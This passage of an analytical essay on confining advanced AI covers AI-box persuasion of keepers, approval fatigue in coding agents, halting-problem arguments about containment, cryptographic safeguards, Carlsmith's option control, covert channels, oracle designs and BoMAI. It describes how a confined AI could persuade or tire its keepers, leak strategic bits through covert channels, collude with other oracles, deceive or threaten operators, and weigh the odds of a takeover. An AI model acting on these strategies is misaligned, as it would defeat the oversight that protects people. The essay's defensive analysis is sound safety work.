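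These results make it harder to believe that a capable system would lack the skill to persuade its keepers. The experiments had excellent controls but involved an easier decision than the keeper's, so they leave open how often skill is enough when the keeper has a strong reason to refuse. The AI-box games tested that situation, but with almost no controls.

### A keeper who was won over

At least one person has come to side with a system he was supposed to be testing. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that he believed the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google had asked him to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. After months of conversations with it, he argued on its behalf inside the company, tried to find it a lawyer and published an edited transcript. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality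 and dismissed him the following month.

There is no sign that LaMDA was trying to get out, and it was far weaker than the models people use now. This makes the case more troubling in one way, because a keeper took the system's side without a capable adversary trying to persuade him. Lemoine also acted largely on moral grounds. If a system might have interests of its own, concern about confining it is not simply a weakness of character, and screening out everyone capable of that concern might leave an employer with staff it would not want.

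But the case also shows an organisation rejecting the claims of an employee whom a model had convinced. Lemoine could not release LaMDA by himself. Google's managers looked into his claims and rejected them, and the company said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with the model and that, as far as it knew, no one else had reached his conclusions. One person among hundreds is a low rate, but if each of them had been able to release the model alone, one convinced person could have been enough.

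### Saying yes without being persuaded

A user who clicks "allow" in a coding agent is a more ordinary gatekeeper. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. The more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each one, and this began within weeks of launch.

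The 93% figure doesn't prove that anyone approved something they should have refused. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, and if only one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Stronger evidence of inattention is that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users did. But they also interrupted it more often while it was working. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the whole job, which can be sensible for someone who knows what to look for. Anthropic expects this approach to work less well as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

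In the AI-box game, the gatekeeper has two hours to focus on one decision and knows exactly what it means. The user of a coding agent may make dozens of decisions in an afternoon, none of them labelled "release". A system trying to gain more freedom might therefore not need to argue for it. It could make requests that all look routine and wait for a tired user to approve the one that mattered. A careless but well-meaning agent could get an unsafe request approved in the same way, without the user noticing the danger.

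Inattention also calls for different remedies from persuasion. A stubborn guard is good protection against argument but may get as bored as anyone else with repeated requests. Asking more often makes persuasion easier to spot in principle, but it also worsens fatigue. Anthropic eventually put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work largely without asking, which cut requests by 84%. With fewer requests to review, a keeper has a better chance of reading them.

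### Would better gatekeeping help?

In Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a gaming forum, a contributor called Arenamontanus passed on the observation that prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few get out that way. He argued that this is because a prisoner has to convince a whole system, which can check decisions and punish disloyal guards, and that is much harder than convincing one person. Yudkowsky's rules remove that system by giving one gatekeeper sole authority and forbidding advice from friends. In 2002, Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left others to try them.

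Whether having several keepers makes release less likely depends on whether all of them must approve it or any one can act alone. Suppose that a system has a 5% chance of persuading any one keeper. If three keepers must all agree to a release, and their judgements are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000. If there are ten keepers and any one of them can open the box alone, it rises to about 40%. The think tank RAND relies on the first kind of calculation in its case for practical safeguards. But independence is doubtful, because the same argument may work on all three keepers, and once it has persuaded one, the others will hear it from a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so the first keeper persuaded might be better at convincing the others than the system is.

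One safeguard is to keep the people who control the system's confinement from talking with it. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the computers and their outside connections to staff with little or no contact with the AI. Another contributor observed that psychologists talk with prisoners constantly without having keys to the cells. This separation would have prevented most of the releases in Yudkowsky's games. Arenamontanus objected, much as Vinge had, that people can free a system by acting on its advice, which the person talking with it could do without a key. The safeguards therefore have to restrict how people use the system's output as well as who controls its computers and connections.

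Rotating the staff gives the system less time to learn about any one keeper, and the decay in Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that a few months away would undo much of its influence. But rotation also exposes more people to the system. If each of them can authorise a release alone, a system that meets hundreds of keepers has a fair chance of eventually meeting someone as receptive as Lemoine. Rotation makes more sense when several people must agree, because the system then needs a majority, or all of them, on its side at once.

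Managers could also slow the conversation down. This measure has the most direct experimental support of the group, because the AI lost its lead over expert humans when it had to write at their length and speed. It still matched the coached debaters, the best human persuaders in the study, so slowing a system doesn't make it harmless. The restriction also makes the system much less useful, and a future system might depend less on volume than those models did.

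Unlike people, automated gatekeepers don't get bored. Anthropic added an "auto mode" to Claude Code that approves safer actions without asking the user, and it stops about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviours before they happen. That may well be better than a tired human would do, though Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people. When the gatekeeper is itself a language model, someone may also be able to persuade it. In the closest available measurement, attempts to slip hostile instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, an agent model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try but 5% to 6% of the time when attackers had 100 tries and could adapt. A confined system that can keep trying would have the same advantage, so an automated gatekeeper should limit attempts and report failed ones to a person.

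The most thorough remedy is to give nobody the authority to grant exceptions, so the system has no one to persuade. Anthropic built the first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to run entirely inside a simulated computer, and no component outside could override its limits. The company reasoned that the limits had to be absolute because office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands they don't understand. It later moved part of the agent outside because any fault in starting the simulated computer made the whole product unusable. The limits on files and network access still apply to any code the agent runs.

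With fixed limits, people choose which folders and connections the agent gets before it starts work, so nothing it writes while working can affect that choice. But they can change the settings later, after reading what it wrote, and its arguments could influence them then.

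## Is containing a superintelligence impossible in principle?

A box whose keepers never gave in could still fail if nobody could tell which of the system's actions were dangerous. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used a 1930s theorem about computer programs to argue that no procedure could reliably identify the dangerous ones. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The central proof is sound, but it shows much less than the title suggests.

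### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops is easy to classify. A harder case is a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year could stop the next day.

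The halting problem is to find a general method that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved that no such method exists, so the problem is called *undecidable*. If someone had such a method, called Halt, they could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. G would then run forever if Halt's answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". When G is given its own text, whatever Halt reports about G is wrong, so Halt can't exist.

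### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is the program that the AI runs and D is its input, which they take to be the state of the world. The function returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if it would harm humans and lets it run if it wouldn't. Containment in their sense therefore has to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one.

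They show that Harm is impossible by building a program around the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, carries out an operation that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful operation.
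4. Suppose that Harm exists and is always right. Applied to HaltHarm, it returns TRUE if T stops on I and FALSE if it doesn't.
5. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so Harm doesn't exist.

If T is the Goldbach program, for instance, a perfect Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm was safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and perform at least one harmful act. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. This extension is the weakest part of their argument, because a system that could run any program need not be disposed to run the harmful ones. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". A prisoner could therefore work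 through the even numbers by hand, having resolved to attack a guard on finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. No general method could predict what such prisoners would do, yet prisons mostly hold them, because a wall can hold a prisoner whose actions no one can predict.

The proof also doesn't depend on the system being smarter than people. It would apply to an ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, and that people use their phones confidently anyway. They reasonably doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but that doubt doesn't follow from the theorem.

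The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), is more careful than the preprint. It limits the claim to "total containment" and states that undecidability does not make every program unpredictable. It also allows that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. Few people would call a system uncontainable if its container had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing.

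### Proving one program safe

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 19,683 arrangements to check.

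The busy beaver puzzle, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard prediction can be, also illustrates this gap. The puzzle is to find which simple machine with a given number of internal states writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can solve it for every number of states. When the paper was written, the best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 others. In 2024 an online collaboration solved the five-state case by proving that no five-state machine that eventually stops runs for longer. The general problem remains undecidable.

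Builders can also make programs easier to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many provably aligned systems, though it leaves out many others. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. In practice, an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> possible values, too many to test. An agent that runs such a network in a loop may never finish unless its builders cap the number of steps. Melo and colleagues recommend such a cap but note that a system that always stops may still be misaligned.

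Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that nobody could restrict a superintelligence so tightly and still use it against epidemics or climate change. This seems plausible to me, but it is a prediction about engineering. Someone would also have to define "harm humans" precisely enough for a computer to check, and redo the proof whenever the system changed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a safety certificate can remain valid automatically only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving.

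### Refusing what nobody can verify

Alfonseca's definition of containment requires the checker to approve every harmless program. Without that requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. In the simplified world of the proof, a checker could accept only programs built entirely from operations known to be harmless. It would reject HaltHarm without working out whether T stops. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the version of HaltHarm that searches for an exception is harmless, so rejecting it is a mistake, but one that causes no harm.

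A cautious checker also handles the trick that defeats Halt. Someone could write a program that reads the checker's verdict on it and does harm only if the verdict is "safe". The checker can't verify this program, so it rejects it, and the program does nothing harmful. The only error is an unnecessary refusal, so the remaining errors in Alfonseca's concession could all be false alarms.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper with one rulebook for what to allow and another for what to forbid, where a machine must be able to check the evidence behind every verdict in finite time. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no rulebook can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. Making the rulebook longer doesn't solve the problem, because any reliable rulebook fails to approve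 some safe program of about its own length. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a related result for any fixed verifier and suggests that each system should instead come with its own proof.

The gatekeeper does not have to classify every program, though. Pérez-Acle shows that it only needs a checkable list containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstruction rarely mattered, because it comes mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. A hostile superintelligence might well design such programs, so this result is only mildly reassuring. The programs still couldn't get past a checker that never accepts without proof, but they could make it refuse a great deal of useful work. The plans people most want from a superintelligence may also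 be too complicated to verify.

Real computers, unlike Turing's abstract machines, have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. But Melo and colleagues point out that an exhaustive check of one computer needs a far bigger computer, which then needs checking too. Pérez-Acle proves that limiting a program's running time makes every rule decidable, but that a checker which is always right must sometimes take almost as long as the program is allowed to run.

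### Barriers that predict nothing

An infusion pump gives a patient medicine at a rate set by software. If its outlet is too narrow to deliver a dangerous dose, the patient is safe from an overdose whatever the software does. Because this barrier limits the effect of the software's orders, the engineers don't have to know whether it will ever order an overdose, a question that could even be undecidable.

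Melo and colleagues describe a software version, in which a filter checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Unlike Harm, the filter does not have to predict anything, because it checks an output that already exists. But it needs a good definition of an acceptable output, and someone has to make sure that the program finishes and that nothing bypasses the filter.

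Alfonseca's proof assumes a perfect barrier. Its first step treats T as harmless because T is isolated from the world, and Harm has to simulate dangerous programs without letting them affect anything outside. So the theorem can't show that isolation fails. Real hardware has flaws that an abstract machine lacks, but whether a superintelligence could exploit them is a question about hardware. Alfonseca and colleagues' better objection to isolation is that people would lose most of the benefits of a superintelligence.

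*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* generalizes the trade-off, arguing that every containment strategy, including boxing, gives up the system's generality, a bound on checking time, or an exact guarantee of safety. Engineers routinely accept such trade-offs, so the result is more a description of what containment requires giving up than a proof that containment is impossible.

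### Limits that also bind a superintelligence

Theory can also help defenders. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. These limits come from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem takes), information theory (how much anyone can learn from a signal) and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that perfect defence is possible.

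A secret key of 256 random bits illustrates the first limit. It has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A computer testing a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10<sup>41</sup>, so a superintelligence can't find the key by guessing. It might find a shortcut, though, because mathematicians have not proved that the ciphers in everyday use have none.

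Vermeer and Heitzenrater develop the idea through a story in which Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. As the authors give AIvan more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, where someone who breaks in through the network can't reach them. They put their equipment behind Faraday shielding, which blocks electromagnetic signals, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, whose security doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

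To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob share a list of truly random numbers in advance, at least as long as the message. Alice moves each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the list, and Bob moves it back. Suppose AIvan intercepts "QX". If the numbers were 10 and 9, the message was "GO", and if they were 3 and 9, it was "NO". All pairs of numbers are equally likely, so the intercepted text reveals nothing about the message except its length, however intelligent AIvan is.

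The guarantee holds only if the numbers are random, stay secret and are never reused. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a LessWrong proposal for confining a superintelligence, acknowledges that the one-time pad failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. AIvan could also try to persuade Bob instead of attacking the cipher. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, and that the defenders can require several people to authorise an action or split a secret among them. These measures have the same strengths and weaknesses as a committee of gatekeepers.

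### Guarding a message and guarding a civilisation

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, points out that a traditional box confines a system at its source, while RAND's safeguards would protect critical infrastructure when a system attacks it. This would mean protecting a great many things, but if it worked, it would also protect people from AI that a criminal or a hostile state had released deliberately, which no laboratory's box can do.

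Alice and Bob have one secret to keep, and their message is short enough that they can use a laborious method. A country has to protect its power stations, water, food, weapons and increasingly its cars, and an attacker can choose the weakest. Many of these can't just be sealed off, because they have to take instructions and act on them. A one-time pad keeps a message secret but does not stop someone from cutting the cable. So I don't think we can infer much from success in the story about whether the larger task is possible.

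The commentary also objects that human attackers have already beaten some of the recommended safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, crossed an air gap. Air gaps can therefore fail, and it would be strange to expect them to hold up better against a superintelligence. But Stuxnet doesn't show that they are useless, since a barrier that fails against one determined attacker can still stop many others.

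The possibility that a superintelligence discovers new science is a harder objection to answer. It might invent a weapon that no existing defence addresses, as physicists did with the atomic bomb. The one-time pad would remain secure as long as the pad stays secret, because its guarantee does not depend on which physics is true. Shielding and locks have no such guarantee, because their designers can only guard against effects they know about.

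Speed is perhaps the most serious practical objection. RAND's approach requires defenders to reassess their security repeatedly, which could take years, while AI might improve much faster. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, supports this worry. It describes an exercise about a large cyberattack that a rogue AI agent might have caused. Participants thought that if one had, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the attack had already spread so widely, and they emphasised building defences beforehand. Vermeer co-wrote both reports, which fit together reasonably well, since safeguards that buy time are of little use to people who haven't prepared a response.

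Vermeer and Heitzenrater's general reply is that a breakable defence can still work. Getting through each layer takes the attacker time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders another chance to notice. For example, if a thief needs an hour to open a bank vault and the guards arrive ten minutes after the alarm, the thief fails. With no alarm, or guards who take two hours, the vault only delays the theft. Vinge's argument from speed is therefore stronger against defences that rely on slow human responses than against barriers that take physical work to overcome, because even a fast thinker has to wait for a machine part to arrive.

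### Removing the options for takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *option control* for changing what an AI can achieve rather than what it wants, which is close to Bostrom's capability control. His post *Option control* describes the ideal case, in which the AI never has an option with a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover. Its motives would then not matter for preventing takeover, though its developers would still have to get useful work out of it.

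For Carlsmith, the central difficulty is that an advanced AI might have strategies that people could neither think of in advance nor recognise while it was carrying them out. People can't block a strategy they can't think of, but they might still catch it in progress. If they can't recognise it either, watching the system doesn't help. This is a much better reason for pessimism than the halting problem, because it requires only a program that its keepers fail to understand in time, rather than one that nobody could classify even in principle.

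Even recognisable strategies can get past an inspector who checks too few actions. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five bad actions to escape, and its overseers review one action in a thousand. The chance that they review none of the five is 99.5%. If the AI needs a thousand bad actions, the chance that at least one is reviewed rises to about 63%, but the AI may have finished before anyone responds. Carlsmith thinks that enough computing power could largely solve the problems of sparse review and slow response, provided there were trustworthy automated reviewers. More computing power wouldn't help reviewers who didn't understand what they saw.

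Other AI systems are the obvious source of better reviewers. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another superintelligent agent from being able to take over. If so, the guards would themselves be dangerous and could cooperate with the system they were guarding. He finds the hypothesis "worryingly plausible" but not obviously true, since developers might get superhuman help from a collection of weaker or more specialised systems that they had better reason to trust. He calls relying on untrusted systems to guard a superintelligence "extremely dicey", because spotting collusion between them might require superhuman ability.

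Carlsmith also argues that option control can be useful without succeeding completely. On his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. It will attempt a takeover if it thinks the chance of success is above 30%. Safeguards that cut its estimate from 50% to 20% would change its decision, even though they left it a real chance of winning. Its developers could also improve the cooperative option, perhaps by giving it limited resources to use as it likes. Neither method is reliable if the AI is almost certain to win, or if it values a takeover so highly that a small chance of success is enough.

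The case for option control is therefore strongest for systems around human level, because people have a better chance of recognising their strategies. Carlsmith thinks that pessimism about boxing superintelligence led researchers to neglect these systems, which could also help with safety research while confined. Developers can also test the safeguards on these systems. If an escape route has five steps, for instance, a team of attackers can try each step separately without ever giving a system the whole route. For a full superintelligence, the attackers would need superhuman ability, and Carlsmith expects that by then people will also need a mature science of controlling motives.

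## Can a confined system answer questions without gaining influence?

A boxed system has to send out answers to be useful, and those answers can do more than inform. The computer scientist Butler Lampson worked on a version of this problem decades before oracles became a topic in AI safety. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), he imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else. The customer needs the program's services but doesn't want it to pass the data to its owner.

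### Secrets in a bill

Cutting off the program's access to files and messages isn't enough, because its owner has to receive a bill. If a tax program may charge any amount from £10.00 to £19.99, it has 1,000 amounts to choose from, so the bill can carry about 10 *bits*. (One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits four, and ten bits 1,024.) The program could charge £14.72 to signal to the owner that the customer earns £47,200, and the customer would see nothing odd about the bill.

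Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel because carrying information is its purpose. His example of a covert channel was a program's load on a shared computer, which another program can observe. Even if this effect is slight, a suitable code can send information through it, though perhaps very slowly.

In principle the customer can close both kinds of channel by deciding what goes into them. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the owner could accept or refuse it, as with an ordinary purchase order. The load is harder to control. The supervising software would have to make the program's use of the machine match a pattern the customer had chosen, for instance by slowing the program down, and Lampson expected that this might be inefficient. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much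 information a covert channel could carry.

For example, limiting the possible charges on a bill slows the leak of information through it. If the owner may charge only £10 or £15, each bill carries one bit, so the program needs ten bills to reveal what it could previously reveal in one. For a customer who uses the program once a year, the same leak would take nine years longer.

### Ten bits at a time

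The keepers of an oracle worry more about what its answers will make people do than about what they reveal. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible message would bring about its release. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* is a more precise version of a boxing method that Armstrong helped to catalogue in 2012. It must choose its answer from a list that, as far as the keepers can tell, contains no such message. If the list is too long to check, the keepers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

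Suppose the list has 1,024 entries. One answer carries at most 10 bits, and fifty answers carry at most 500, about as much as 62 characters of ordinary computer text, which is enough for a short instruction. Fifty answers can form about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> different sequences, so keepers who had checked all 1,024 entries would still have checked almost none of the sequences.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose making the reward *episodic*, so that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards could spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking answers. Using several oracles creates the same danger. In one of their examples, the keepers trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to pick from 1,024 answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first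 half before they run the second oracle. If they can't check either half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain from its release.

The 500-bit figure covers only the channel that the keepers know about. An oracle that can choose when to answer can also send information through its timing, much as a program can by varying the computer's load in Lampson's example. The keepers can close this second channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

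Even a permitted answer can influence events. If an oracle is asked which company's shares will rise most next week, it might name one only because investors will buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Other questions also need a fair test of the answer. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

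These restrictions leave a rather limited assistant, which is why *The AGI Containment Problem* treats allowing only a few multiple-choice questions as a form of containment that sacrifices much of the system's usefulness.

### One bit can be enough

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that it is a mistake to limit capacity as if every bit were equally dangerous when the sender is *strategic*. A strategic sender can work out which fact would do the most harm. Lampson's tax program had no reason to prefer one fragment of the customer's records to another, but a strategic program would leak the most harmful one.

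Suppose a company's confidential records fill a million bits and show, among other things, whether it will accept a takeover offer. The program that processes them can send its owner a bill for either £10 or £15. If program and owner both single out the takeover as the fact that matters, £15 can mean yes. The bill then leaks only a millionth of the records, but that bit may hold most of what they are worth to a speculator. The program doesn't have to use any of the channel's capacity to identify the fact, because the owner already knows which one the bill refers to. Schroeder de Witt cites early evidence that language models are good at settling on the same obvious choice without communicating.

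So a bound on the information that escapes need not bound the harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, the older reasoning still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the information content, or *entropy*, of the most harmful fact available to them.

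The last condition can be very strict. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. But if one customer in 1,000 has a certain diagnosis, learning whether a particular customer has it conveys only about 0.011 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. A channel that carries one bit per customer then has almost 90 times the capacity needed.

Schroeder de Witt accepts, however, that ordinary capacity limits work against harms that require sending a great many bits. If a model's weights fill a terabyte, a channel carrying 500 bits a day would need more than 40 million years to copy them out. A low-bandwidth oracle may still be able to send a damaging signal, but it isn't going to copy its own weights out through its answers.

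Schroeder de Witt's argument doesn't apply directly to an oracle with an honest keeper, because it assumes two parties cooperating against a third, and the keeper isn't looking for hidden meanings. A single bit is then dangerous mainly because of what the keeper does with the plain answer, such as approving one of two drugs. The argument does apply directly if the oracle has an accomplice who can see its answers. Another copy of the same model that reads a published forecast might serve as one.

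The note reports no experiments, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that earlier work on information flow had already distinguished leakage from harm. But he is right that a designer can't treat a number of bits as a safety limit. He also doubts that better monitoring will solve the problem, because the abilities that make agents useful, such as planning and anticipating what others think, also help them choose which bit to send. He wants designers to limit harm even when some hidden communication gets through, and to rely more on the agents' incentives.

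### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, relies on incentives and does not limit the length of an answer. The oracle earns reward only for answers that no person reads. After it answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer. If the answer is erased, an automated system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the event in question and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before its keepers read the answer.

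The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is what actually happens and *S* is the score. *I* equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score has to follow a *proper scoring rule*, under which the oracle expects to do best by reporting its honest expectation. One such rule gives 100 points minus the square of the error.

Suppose the keepers ask 200 questions and erase 5% of the answers, so on average they lose 10 and read 190. A perfect oracle earns 100 points for each erased answer, or about 1,000 in total, while an oracle whose answers are all off by 6 earns 64 for each, or about 640. Now suppose the oracle can think of an answer that would persuade its readers to release it. The keepers read only answers whose reward is already fixed at zero, so persuading them earns nothing. If the answer is erased, it would probably score badly. The oracle therefore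 does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its basic profit. If the forecast was public, it influenced investors and customers, and the company made 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from the cases where nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but its public forecasts stayed wrong.

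An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts could have done better by announcing 10.5. The company would then have made 4.2 plus 6.3, exactly as forecast, and the announcement would have raised its profit by 75%. Such an oracle can choose which future to bring about, and the reward gives it no reason to choose one that people would like.

Whether the counterfactual oracle's error matters depends on what people want to know. A town that asks about flood damage next spring wants to hear what will happen if nobody acts on the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope for self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm. But an investor who wants to know a company's actual profit gets the wrong number. The paper also describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that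 the system uses for planning, so the keepers would not have to discard real answers.

The design also limits the keepers to questions that an automated scorer can settle without anyone having read the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only if someone will test the treatment even after an erasure. The oracle is therefore better suited to forecasting than to suggesting things that nobody would otherwise have tried. The scorer must also resist manipulation. After an erasure, the keepers must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

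An oracle with no motive to manipulate anyone can still do damage. For example, an honest forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on it. The safety argument also assumes that the system maximises this reward, but a trained oracle might have another aim that it could advance by having people read its answers.

### An agent that cares about one sealed episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed for the many tasks that need a conversation. It is myopic because it tries to maximize only the reward in its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it writes text on a screen and a human operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. Opening the door ends the episode, and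 any remaining steps earn no reward.

A powerful reward-maximiser would ordinarily have a reason to seize power, since it could then control its own rewards. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who must first leave the room. By then the rewards for the episode are already settled, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

This assumes that BoMAI understands its situation correctly, but it has to learn how the world works and might learn something slightly wrong. The computer stores the operator's rewards in its memory, so BoMAI might come to believe that the stored number is what counts. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience fits this belief just as well as the correct one.

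Cohen and colleagues respond by biasing BoMAI towards world-models that need little memory to predict an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra cells, so the penalty should favour models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends.

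They call a world-model *benign* if its rewards do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will at some point start using benign models and never again use any other kind. It rests on two main assumptions:

- BoMAI starts out giving some probability to the true model of the world;
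- any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.

The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. A human mentor sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions while it is learning, and another theorem shows that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This theorem also assumes that BoMAI gave some probability to the mentor's actual way of choosing actions.

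The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as described, because BoMAI would have to consider and simulate an enormous number of possible worlds. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still calls the design impractical. The second assumption is plausible but unproven. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard and found that the agents used more memory in larger environments. This finding is only loosely related to what the theorem requires, and they present it as a proof of concept.

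The theorem also doesn't establish when BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door stops its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely for a system that starts with no knowledge and never sees the outside world directly. The argument would apply poorly to a language model, which, before anyone could put it in the room, has been trained on a large part of what people have written.

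A confined system can also affect the world through answers that the operator carries out. BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing, so its answers have to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because operators who discover a faulty answer can learn from it. The operators might ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and become better judges with each round. This is reasonable if the faulty answer is a bad essay, but a faulty drug or reactor design could hurt people before anyone discovered the fault, and an agent that is indifferent to the outside world has no reason to prevent this.

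BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator rewarded it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room. The operator would also have to discard the answer, which is a small loss.

### Tools and agents

Even if one of these designs worked, developers would still have to choose it over a less restricted one. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought question-answering systems might be the natural choice. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting what Karnofsky called "tool" AI.

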